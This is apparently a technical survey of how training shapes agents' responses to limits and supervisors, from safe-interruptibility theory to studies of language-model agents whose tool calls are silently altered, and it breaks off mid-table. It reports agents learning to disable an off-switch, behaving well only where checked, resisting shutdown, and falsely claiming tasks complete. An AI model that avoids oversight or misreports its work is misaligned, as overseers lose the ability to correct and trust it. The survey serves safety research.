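A filter may not cover every constraint. On the two hardest quadrotor tasks, the filter of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron prevented violations of the constraints it covered, but the agents broke other constraints in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps. Adding a penalty for all violations, with a weight that adjusted itself during training, brought both figures to 0.0% and lowered the return by 2% and 4%.

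The weight λ multiplies the cost in the training objective. The learner raises λ while the average cost is above its allowed level and lowers it while the cost is below. λ therefore accumulates past errors, as a controller's integral does. Programs usually clip λ to a fixed range, and if they store only the clipped value, nothing can build up beyond that range. But some methods adjust λ with a PID controller that has a separate integral, which can wind up while λ is clipped.

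Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use an anti-windup rule for this case. With e as the average cost minus its limit, and with their settings, each batch of training data leads to the update

```
I_new = I + e
v     = λ + 0.2·e + 0.02·I_new + 0.05·(change in e)
λ_new = v, clipped to between 0 and 50
```

If v is outside the range and the error would push v further out, the rule keeps the old I instead of I_new. This is conditional integration, modified in the usual way so that the integral can still move back towards the range.

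Suppose the weight and the integral start at 0, and the cost stays 0.5 below its limit for 200 batches. Without the rule, the integral falls to −100 while the weight stays at 0. If the cost then rises to 0.5 above the limit, the weight remains at 0 for another 190 batches, so the violation goes unpenalized. With the rule, the integral is still 0 and the weight starts to rise with the first batch above the limit. Conversely, after a long period above the limit, a wound-up integral can keep the weight at 50 when the cost is already acceptable, and the agent gives up reward for no benefit.

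Hou and colleagues prove that the integral can't grow while the weight is at a bound and the error pushes outward, but not that training converges or that the resulting policy is safe. They also switched the rule off in three simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The average cost in the worst 5% of episodes rose in all three, with the largest rise in a navigation task, from 0.414 to 0.668. The runs varied too much for them to call the difference significant.

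## How training makes an agent ignore, adapt to or avoid its limits

Limits often apply in some places and not in others. For example, a supervisor may watch one room of a warehouse but not the next. An agent trained under such a limit may learn to ignore it, to do as well as it can within it, or to go where it doesn't apply. Which of these it learns depends largely on how the learning algorithm uses its records, which the designer can choose.

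### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt use a function P_A to describe how a limit changes the agent's actions. Their model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, combines P_A with the possible states and actions, the probability that executing action a in state s leads to state s', the reward R(s, a) for executing a in s, and a discount γ. The learner adjusts the virtual policy π, but the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the executed action.

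P_A takes the whole policy as its input, so a limit in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. For example, a supervisor might first run the agent in a simulation and, if it misbehaves, stop it in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways a learner can respond to a limit. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it prefers actions that the limit is less likely to change at the current step, and an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers to move to states where the limit restricts it less. Despite the names, a learner can have either incentive without intending anything or having any record that the limit exists. It can develop both just from seeing which behaviour earns more reward. The incentives can also be harmless, as when a robot learns to keep off a slippery floor where its motors can't carry out its commands.

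### Four objectives and what they do with a limit

Several definitions of the best policy are equivalent when every chosen action takes effect. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions lead to different policies once a limit changes actions.

*Reward maximisation* means finding the policy with the highest average total reward, however that reward comes about. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and keeping those that score well. The result is the best policy for the environment with the limit in place, so this objective allows incentives both to adapt to the limit and to avoid it.

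*Bellman optimality* works with a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after executing action a in state s. The values must satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (average over s' of max Q(s', a'))

where the maximum is over the next action a'. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, because it assumes that the agent will execute the best action at the next step. The solution is therefore the best policy for an environment without the limit. The *Q-learning* algorithm finds it, provided that the agent keeps executing every action in every state. Neither incentive arises, but the agent also won't adapt to damage that makes its actions unreliable.

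The other two objectives replace the maximum with the value of a particular next action. With the *virtual policy value*, the learner draws that action from its own policy, whatever the agent actually does next. The solution is again the best policy for an environment without the limit. The Sarsa algorithm modified in this way, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, finds this policy if the agent explores less and less over time.

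Empirical Sarsa learns the *empirical policy value* by using the next action that the agent actually executed, so the values are correct for the behaviour that results from the limit. But when choosing an action, the agent takes the one with the highest value as if it were certain to take effect. The agent therefore accounts for the limit at later steps but ignores it at the current one, so only the state incentive is possible.

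This last objective sometimes has no solution. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. With a discount of 0.9, action 3 followed by action 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch from action 1 to action 3. But the limit turns action 3 into action 2 whenever the policy is certain to choose 3. Action 3 is then followed by action 2 and is worth 1 − 0.9 · 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back to action 1, which makes action 3 worth 2.8 again.

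| Objective | Algorithm | Can favour actions that escape the limit | Can favour states where the limit binds less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

### Experiments with the four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between a simulation and the real task, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either one, it can do the task properly or exploit the flaw, which gives 1 more reward. A supervisor checks what the agent would do in the simulation and, if it would exploit the flaw, aborts the real task, which gives a penalty of 3.

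In 100 training runs, each algorithm arrived at the same policy every time. The last column follows from the task's rewards.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task | Exploits | Exploits, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Exploits, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits, aborted | 0.6 |
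| Evolution strategies | Real task | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always did the real task properly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by learning to behave well only where the supervisor checked, though they needed far more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument for a test or pilot project, but a weaker one for an agent in service, which would fail at nearly every real task until someone corrected the reward.

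They also used two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid-based environments for testing safety. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal, but the agent can take a detour that disables the stop. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa did not disable the stop but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the stop but avoided the whisky.

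No algorithm got both right, because all of them treated the two changes alike. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by drunkenness. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can treat the two differently by choosing which action the learner records. If it records the action from before the change, the change becomes part of how the environment behaves, and even Q-learning will account for it. This works only if the change depends on what the agent does in the current state, so it doesn't work for the supervisor who checks a simulation.

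### Safe interruptions

The earliest results concern a simpler limit, where an operator sometimes takes over. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, it has a reason to stay inside, although the designer wanted it to prioritize the outdoor work.

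Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its values with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the operator imposed. Langlois and Everitt later generalised this change as Virtual Sarsa.

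The proofs still hold if the operator interrupts more and more reliably, as long as the probability rises gradually, for example as 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. If the operator always interrupted from the start, the agent might never try some actions and so never learn their value.

Leike and colleagues saw the predicted difference in neural-network learners. In their task, the agent has to pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the episode. A2C learned to disable the interruption, while Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, didn't. But Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the program, which made it learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent proposed.

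Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*, like A2C) or about another one (*off-policy*, like Q-learning). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it draws its actions from the current policy and still ignores the limit. The difference depends instead on which action the algorithm uses in its update.

### The two-room example

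A limit can therefore affect what an agent learns simply because the agent gets no feedback when the limit cuts back its action. The following example is derived from the definitions above rather than from an experiment.

An agent can walk to room A or room B, each one step away. At the door it can choose "go", which takes it inside, gives it a reward and ends the episode, or "wait", which gives it nothing. The reward in room A is 10, but a supervisor turns "go" into "wait" half the time. The reward in room B is 9.5, and there is no supervisor. The discount factor is 0.9.

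Suppose the supervisor reports each change and a Q-learner records the executed action. Every "go" in its records for room A then paid 10, and the other attempts appear as "wait". The learner values the routes at

```
route to A:   0.9 · 10  = 9.00
route to B:   0.9 · 9.5 = 8.55
```

and goes to the supervised room.

Now suppose the supervisor changes the action silently, so the learner can record only what it chose. Half of its "go" records for room A paid 10, and the other half paid nothing and left it at the door. The value V of standing at that door satisfies

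```
V = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0.9 · V,   so V = 5 / 0.55 = 9.09

route to A:   0.9 · 9.09 = 8.18
route to B:   0.9 · 9.5  = 8.55
```

and the learner goes to the unsupervised room.

The supervisor and the algorithm behaved identically in both cases, so the silence alone gave the agent a reason to avoid supervision. With these rewards, this happens whenever the supervisor intervenes in more than about 34% of attempts.

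However, the second learner's estimate is correct. Going to room A yields 8.18 on average, because waiting takes time. The first learner estimates 9.00 for room A but gets 8.18, when it could have had 8.55 in room B. Ignoring the limit lowers its return by about 4%.

Whether a 4% loss is acceptable depends on why the limit exists. If the supervisor is there to protect people, most designers would accept the loss to keep the agent from avoiding supervision. But if the limit comes from a door that sticks half the time, the loss is the same and there is no benefit to having the agent ignore the door.

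A machine may have both kinds of limit. Suppose a car's agent chooses to brake at 8 m/s², a safety supervisor reduces this to 6, and worn brakes deliver 5. By the same reasoning, a Q-learner should record 6, the command the brakes received. It then learns what a command of 6 achieves with these brakes, without learning to avoid the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt didn't test this combination.

Ignoring interruptions is also a poor choice when they are predictable. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone interrupts for an hour at 2 am every night. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should prepare its work so that the interruption does little harm. They suggest this may require a completely different solution.

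### When a report is not enough

The first learner in the example ignores the supervisor because of how Q-learning uses the report. Given the same report, Empirical Sarsa correctly records that "go" gives a reward of 10, but it also takes into account that half of its future attempts will become "wait". This brings the value of the route to A back to 8.18, so the agent avoids the supervisor even with complete and accurate reports.

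A common refinement of Q-learning can have a similar effect. To learn faster, many programs add up the rewards from several real steps before they use an estimated value. Those steps include any waiting the supervisor caused. Leike and colleagues switched this refinement off in Rainbow to avoid partly on-policy behaviour.

For Q-learning's guarantee to hold, the supervisor must also let the action through sometimes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a limit that always blocks an action, such as a bank's fixed cap on transfers. If "go" always becomes "wait" in room A, a learner that records executed actions never records "go" there, and the value of "go" stays at its initial setting. If that setting was 10, the agent goes to room A and waits at the door forever, but if it was 0, the agent goes to room B.

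Another problem arises when the supervisor knows something that the agent doesn't. Suppose room A gives a reward of 10 on half of all days and −10 on the others, and the supervisor blocks "go" on exactly the bad days. Every executed "go" earned 10, so the learner values the route at 9.00. If someone removes the supervisor, the room is worth 0 on average, but the agent keeps going there. Recording executed actions kept the agent from avoiding the supervisor, but the agent now relies on the supervisor and its learned values don't show this. The model of Langlois and Everitt excludes this case, because P_A depends only on the policy and the state.

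Another option is to leave the interrupted steps out of the records. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider several agents that learn side by side, where interrupting one can affect what the others learn. They show that the agents can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations. This again requires the limit to report what it did. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce another bias. In the example with good and bad days, removing them would leave only the good days.

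A planner that reasons about its reports can also adapt to them. After 100 attempts at room A, 50 of which became "wait", it can estimate that the supervisor blocks half of its attempts, calculate 8.18, and choose room B. The reports thus give it the information it needs to avoid the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which re-analyses the modified-action model, notes that ignoring what one knows about such overrides is generally suboptimal. A designer who wants a planner to ignore a supervisor therefore has to build this into the planner's model or objective, because accurate reports won't have that effect.

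### Penalties and compensation for interventions

Training sometimes penalizes every correction, which can help a learner that can't tell actions beyond a limit apart. In the two-room example, the penalty also makes avoidance worse. If the penalty is 1 per correction and the learner records the actions it chose, the value of the route to A falls from 8.18 to 7.36.

Some methods train the agent mainly to avoid interventions, on the theory that a human intervenes whenever the agent does something wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this works if the human intervenes at every departure from the best action, because the agent can then avoid interventions only by doing the task well. When the human intervenes only in particular dangerous situations, many policies avoid interventions without achieving anything.

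In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. Under an earlier method, which optimised only for avoiding interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. It triggered no interventions but never landed, which is a compliant failure. Pronovost and colleagues instead penalised interventions while keeping the agent close to an existing policy that already contained some knowledge of the task. Their lander landed successfully, and their method also improved performance more consistently when interventions were rare or uninformative. However, it requires a useful policy to start from.

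The opposite approach is to compensate the agent for interventions. Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong to add a reward that cancels the bias from an interruption. In the two-room example, waiting one step reduces a prospect of 10 to 9, so the compensation is 1 per intervention. The door of room A is then worth 10 even to a learner that records chosen actions:

0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 · 10) = 10

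But the designer has to know how much reward the agent loses from each intervention. If the compensation is 2 instead of 1, the door is worth 10.9, which is more than it would be worth without a supervisor, so the agent has a reason to seek interventions.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

None of these proofs establishes what happens with language models. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, while developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-gradient methods can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a task where the limit favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms they tested, and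 they left the explanation to future work.

The two-room example suggests that training could teach an agent to avoid supervision. GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models, samples several runs from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely. If it scored runs by their discounted reward, those through the supervised room A would average 8.18 and those through room B 8.55. Training would then favour room B whether or not the supervisor reported its changes, because the method compares whole runs. If waiting did not reduce the reward, runs through room A would earn the full 10 and training would favour that room. For this kind of training, how much reward the agent loses to an intervention may therefore matter more than whether the supervisor reports it. This too is a derivation, and real training runs are much less tidy.

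In the closest experiment, Çağatan and Zhao (2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*) gave language models text versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. They tested the off-switch task only on models they hadn't trained on it. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, got nearly the highest possible safety score, but only because it wrongly treated the cell where interruptions happen as an object to collect.

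Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with GRPO on a related task, where a shortcut brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40, but only about 25 on a hidden score that also measured safety. The models showed no such gap before training, but they were so poor at the task that a gap could hardly have appeared. The supervisor punished the agent but never changed its actions, so the result shows how training can lead an agent to exploit gaps in supervision, but not how the agent would respond to a hard limit.

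Language models can respond to what they believe about their training as well as to the rewards they have experienced. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the *grader*, the program that scores the model's work, rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to complete a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

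A language model might adapt to a limit that it has only read about, whereas a table of Q-values changes only through recorded steps. But Højmark and colleagues studied beliefs about grading, and beliefs about hard limits may work differently.

Tests of finished models can't identify what in their training caused them to resist shutdown either. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into the middle of seven models' tasks. None of the models complied in every scenario, and one model's resistance rate reached 11.7% in one set of tasks.

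Unclear instructions can produce similar behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which three models received a shutdown notice but kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by another team, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Resistance that mostly disappears with clearer wording is weak evidence that training taught the model to avoid being stopped.

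None of these studies ran a direct test. Such a test would train copies of the same language model under the same limit, varying only whether a copy is told when the limit changes its actions and how large a penalty it receives for each change. It would then compare how often the copies choose the supervised option.

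## What language-model agents do when a tool call is silently changed

Suppose the paying agent has 2,000 dollars in its account and orders three transfers of 500, but the bank silently caps each one at 200. The agent's ledger shows 1,500 dollars sent and 500 left, but the bank has sent 600 and still holds 1,400. The gap is 900 dollars and grows by 300 with each further transfer of 500. If the user asks whether there is enough money for an 800-dollar purchase, the agent will wrongly say no.

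This accumulated error is *ledger drift*. The bank can prevent it by returning the executed amount, so that the agent can enter 200 instead of 500. If the ledger has already drifted, the agent can correct it by looking up the balance.

The gap is the sum of the differences between chosen and executed actions, the same differences that back-calculation uses to correct a controller's integral. Like windup, the gap may cause trouble only later. But a wound-up integral makes the controller push too hard for too long, while a drifted ledger makes the agent stop too early. The integral also comes down by itself once the measured error changes sign, whereas the gap remains until someone checks the balance, even if the bank has lifted the cap.

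Back-calculation is part of the controller's formula, so the controller always applies it, but a language model may receive "200 of 500 sent" and still write that it has paid the invoice.

An agent's text record can also drift from what happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, describes an agent that was booking a flight. It clicked the Pay button, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that a message had confirmed the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent wrote that it could see the reservation details, again without checking. It then created two calendar events for "confirmed" flights and told the user that the booking was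 complete. No limit had changed the call, but the agent likewise based its later steps on an unchecked entry in its record.

### How a command changes on its way to the program

Yang and colleagues did the most detailed study of silently changed calls. They looked at shell commands, the lines of text that start programs on a computer. A command goes through five steps: the harness packages it, a wrapper adds its own text, the shell interprets the result, the operating system passes the pieces on, and the target program interprets them again.

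Tool calls can be truncated on this path. On Windows, agents often use Git Bash, a version of the usual Linux shell. One of its components cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters, so a 10,000-character script sent this way loses its end. This is a hard limit, though it wasn't designed to restrain agents.

A tool call can also lose its quotation marks. Yang and colleagues asked agents to test a file named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The name needs quotation marks because the shell otherwise treats `&` as an instruction. One common way of starting PowerShell, a Windows shell, strips them. All 13 models that the team reached through an online service quoted the name correctly, but every first attempt failed.

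In a second task, the same models had to save a change to a code repository with a message that contained quotation marks. Unlike in the first task, they got no error. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway.

Git Bash can also merge double backslashes into single ones. In Python, this changes `"C:\\new"`, which refers to a folder called "new", into `"C:\new"`, where `\n` means a line break. The program may still run but look for the wrong folder.

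### How often this happened in real use

Yang and colleagues measured such changes by replaying recorded commands, but replaced the program that would have run them with one that only reported what it received. They then applied the original program's rules to decide whether a difference in the text changed the action.

The study covered 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. The developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on Windows. Most calls were too simple to be at risk. Of the 11,982 that contained features such as program code, backslashes or long text, 1,199 changed on the way (10.0% of those calls and about 2.5% of all calls).

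The rate was 12.0% for the at-risk calls through Claude Code's Bash tool. It was 67% for calls with a double backslash and 100% for calls of at least 8,000 characters. Among the calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action without an error.

These rates don't apply to every computer. On Linux, many harnesses pass the whole command to the shell as a single argument, and the team checked more than 165,000 calls made this way and found no changes. Four other harnesses altered some commands on Linux because they type, split or escape the commands, or pass them to a different shell. The problem depends on how the harness starts the command, so the harness's developer can fix it.

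### Retries and misplaced blame

Among the recorded calls, 426 failed with a Bash or Python syntax error. In 84 of these, the agent had made a mistake, and in 36 the error came from another program that the command had started. In the other 306, the agent's text was valid but was damaged on its way to being run, and the error message still presented the fault as an error in what the agent had written.

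An agent that believes such a message starts changing a command that was already correct. The agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures, in two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retrying and didn't retry the other 114. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many *tokens* (the units of text that model providers charge for) as one clean request. On the team's benchmark, damaged paths multiplied the number of tokens used per solved task by 2.4 overall and by 12.3 in the worst case.

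People who read the transcript can make the same mistake as the agent. Yang and colleagues had two annotators label 102 failed calls, and the annotators attributed 56 of the failures to the path. A published method in which a language model reads the transcript and identifies the cause attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent. The team's own method, which checks what each step received, identified 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

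Silent changes to tool calls can also distort comparisons between models. With direct calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more of 135 multi-step tasks than Hermes 3, a model based on Llama 3.1. On one of the PowerShell launches, Qwen solved two fewer than Hermes. A company relying on the second result would choose the model that happened to trigger fewer faults.

### Deliver the call as written, or refuse it

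Yang and colleagues built a repair called INTACT, which sends each command by a route that the damaging step doesn't interpret. For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT writes the command to a file and has the shell run the file, rather than adding more quotation marks, which often just moves the damage to the next step. If no route can carry the command, INTACT refuses it and tells the agent what it didn't execute and why. For example, the older Windows shell cmd.exe stops reading at the first line break, so INTACT refuses multi-line commands there.

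In the working sessions, INTACT rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed, adding about 4 milliseconds to each. The team also replayed failed benchmark tasks, keeping the agent's actions the same and repairing only the damaged steps. This turned 137 of the 173 tasks in which a call had changed into successes, but none of the 187 in which no call had changed, which is good evidence that the damage caused the failures.

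INTACT also helped live agents. On the worst launch, three models solved 9 of 405 multi-step tasks without the repair and 74 with it. The total with the repair is still low because these models often failed the tasks even when every command arrived unchanged.

### Why showing the agent the change did not help

A simpler remedy, suggested by anti-windup, is to tell the agent what the program received. Yang and colleagues tested this by making each tool result show the command as sent, the command as received, and the step that had changed it. Two Qwen2.5 models solved 7 and 12 of 135 multi-step tasks on one PowerShell launch, and 0 and 3 on the other. None of these results differed significantly from those of agents without this information.

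The likely reason is that the agents had no way to repair the path their commands took. When a controller learns of a cut, it can correct its integral term, and an agent making a payment can send another 200 dollars or ask someone to raise the cap. These agents could only write another command, which went through the same damaging steps.

Describing the path in the prompt reduced the number of tasks one model solved on one set from 50 to 36. The model began joining its commands with `&&`, which that version of PowerShell rejects.

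The comparison covered only models from 2024. A more capable model might have found a way around the damage, for instance by encoding the command so that it got through intact. The comparison also counted only solved tasks, so an agent that used the information to report its failure honestly got no credit.

### False completion reports

On tasks built around the changes observed in real use, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70%) as complete. Some of these runs failed for reasons other than a changed call. The four models tested were Qwen3-Coder-Plus, two Qwen2.5 models and Hermes 3, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

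An agent may make a false report because it got no signal that a tool call failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up a fact, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model never misreported the result. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model misreported it 45.3% of the time. It gave the placeholder as the answer, invented a value, or gave a false reason for not answering. When the reply broke off before the value, with no placeholder, the rate was only 3.5%.

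Requiring the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Because every tool result in the test was unusable, the test can't show how often this line would make a model reject a good result. The line also depends on clues in the tool's reply that something went wrong. The bank's silent cap gives no such clues, so an honest agent would write "OK".

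An agent may also claim success despite evidence of failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) proposes testing for this by showing the model a failed tool call and checking that it doesn't claim anything it didn't observe. For example, the model shouldn't say "the tests pass" if the test program crashed.

Current models do this too. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms. In simulation, Claude Code ended 82% of its failed runs by claiming success, and Codex 71%. The failure was often visible in the last camera images the agent had received. A language model that saw only those images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Most of the time, the agent had made the claim without looking again.

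Bai and colleagues also added reports on whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, a difference of only one run because each condition had 16 failed runs. Reports on single actions may also be too narrow, because every grasp can succeed while the task fails. An agent that makes payments may know the executed amount of each transfer, but it still has to check whether the invoice is settled.

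In a similar test with robots, *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in only 15% of its failed attempts, and two systems with Opus models did so in 34% and 27%. Some attempts ran out of budget before the agent could report anything, which lowers the share of false claims.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 1,730 failed runs by eight models in simulated customer service. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim without checking it. The kind of task mattered as well:

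| Source | Models | Task | Failed runs reported as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Plus, two Qwen2.5 models, Hermes 3 | Shell commands prone to damage | 70% |
| Advani | Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline and retail service | 45% and 47% |
| Advani | The same eight | Telecom service | 3% |
| Advani | GPT-4o and three other older models | Personal apps | 76% |
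| Bai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Robot arms | 82% and 71% |
| *CodeActionBench* | GPT-6 Astra | Robots | 15% |

The personal-app figure covers only runs where the agent explicitly reported success or failure. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the account or device, which may have discouraged false reports. But telecom was only one set of tasks, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

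Having another language model read the transcript is a poor way to catch false successes. Advani tried five models as judges. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in the customer service runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it found 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms.

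### Edits that land in the wrong place

Drift does further damage when a later action depends on the faulty record. Suppose an agent inserts a line near the top of a file and the insertion is silently lost. Every line number below that point in the agent's record is now too high by one. If the agent then replaces lines 40 to 52, it overwrites one line it meant to keep and leaves one it meant to remove. The editor carries out this replacement exactly as sent, so comparing the chosen edit with the executed one would show no difference.

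*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits on 224 Python files. When the lines in a file had shifted by one, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of cases. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in an unchanged file, because some names occurred twice. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never changed the wrong part of the file, as long as the editor rejected quotations that matched more than one place.

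A quotation works because it lets the editor check the agent's assumption about the file. A payment order could do the same by including the amount the agent believes is still owed on the invoice. The payment service could then refuse the order if its own records showed a different amount.

Requiring quoted text to match the file exactly blocks many good edits when the file has changed slightly. Althoubi therefore built a guard that accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best one. The guard made one silent error in 8,320 trials. On altered files, it applied only 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for an editor that took the best approximate match. That looser editor misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

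The same study checked shell commands before they ran. Testing whether the shell accepts the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Checking the options too caught 95.8%, but rejected 10% of the valid commands. Almost all the edits and commands were artificial, and the only 42 commands and nine edits from a live model, an unspecified version of Claude, were all valid. The results therefore show which formats are dangerous, but not how often agents get into these situations.

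### Checks that the harness enforces

Online services sometimes ignore a filter and return too many results, with no sign of an error in the reply. The SilentProbe study found this in commercial services. The harness can still detect the problem by sending further queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 samples and the agent requests a count of the human ones. The service ignores the filter and returns 400. The harness then requests a count of the non-human samples, and the service returns 400 again. The two counts should add up to 400 but add up to 800, so the filter can't have worked.

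Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built this check into a harness called SilentGuard. They found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, and then gave agents counting questions on a test catalogue with built-in faults. They used seven open models, including Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These were the shares of wrong answers when a fault was present:

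| What the harness does | Open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the agent that the check failed | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the suspect value | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With the open models, a warning alone barely reduced wrong answers. The agents noticed the warning, since 40% of their wrong answers after one mentioned it, but they gave the number anyway. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped a great deal, but only when combined with the warning. With a prompt that urged caution and gave the same permission, but without any check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

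Information about a changed call seems to help mainly when the agent also has an acceptable next step. Sethi and colleagues' results support this, since their extra line gave the model an accepted way to report failure. So does the experiment with damaged commands, where agents learned exactly what had gone wrong but could do nothing useful about it. Even with an acceptable next step, the effect depends on the model. With a warning and permission, the open models' rates of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, while withholding the value gave far more consistent results.

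SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by returning "cannot be determined", which made up 96% of the open models' answers under a fault. Their correct answers under a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while their accuracy without a fault did not change. SilentGuard also misses some faults. When Dip and colleagues ran six new kinds of fault through the harness without a model, the share of wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative version that tried to work out the right count gave 102 wrong answers to the same 216 questions and marked 49 of those wrong answers as verified.

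A harness could run a similar check on the paying agent's ledger. The opening balance minus the recorded transfers should equal the current balance, but here 2,000 minus 1,500 is 500 and the bank reports 1,400. Comparing the two after each transfer, and withholding "success" until they match, would catch the cap at the first payment. This works only if nobody else uses the account, because other people's payments would also cause a mismatch.

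## What to tell an agent after refusing its action

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 dollars and has already spent 60. It orders a purchase of 70 with only 40 left, and the guard refuses. The guard's reply could include any of the following:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| The action did not take effect | "Not executed." |
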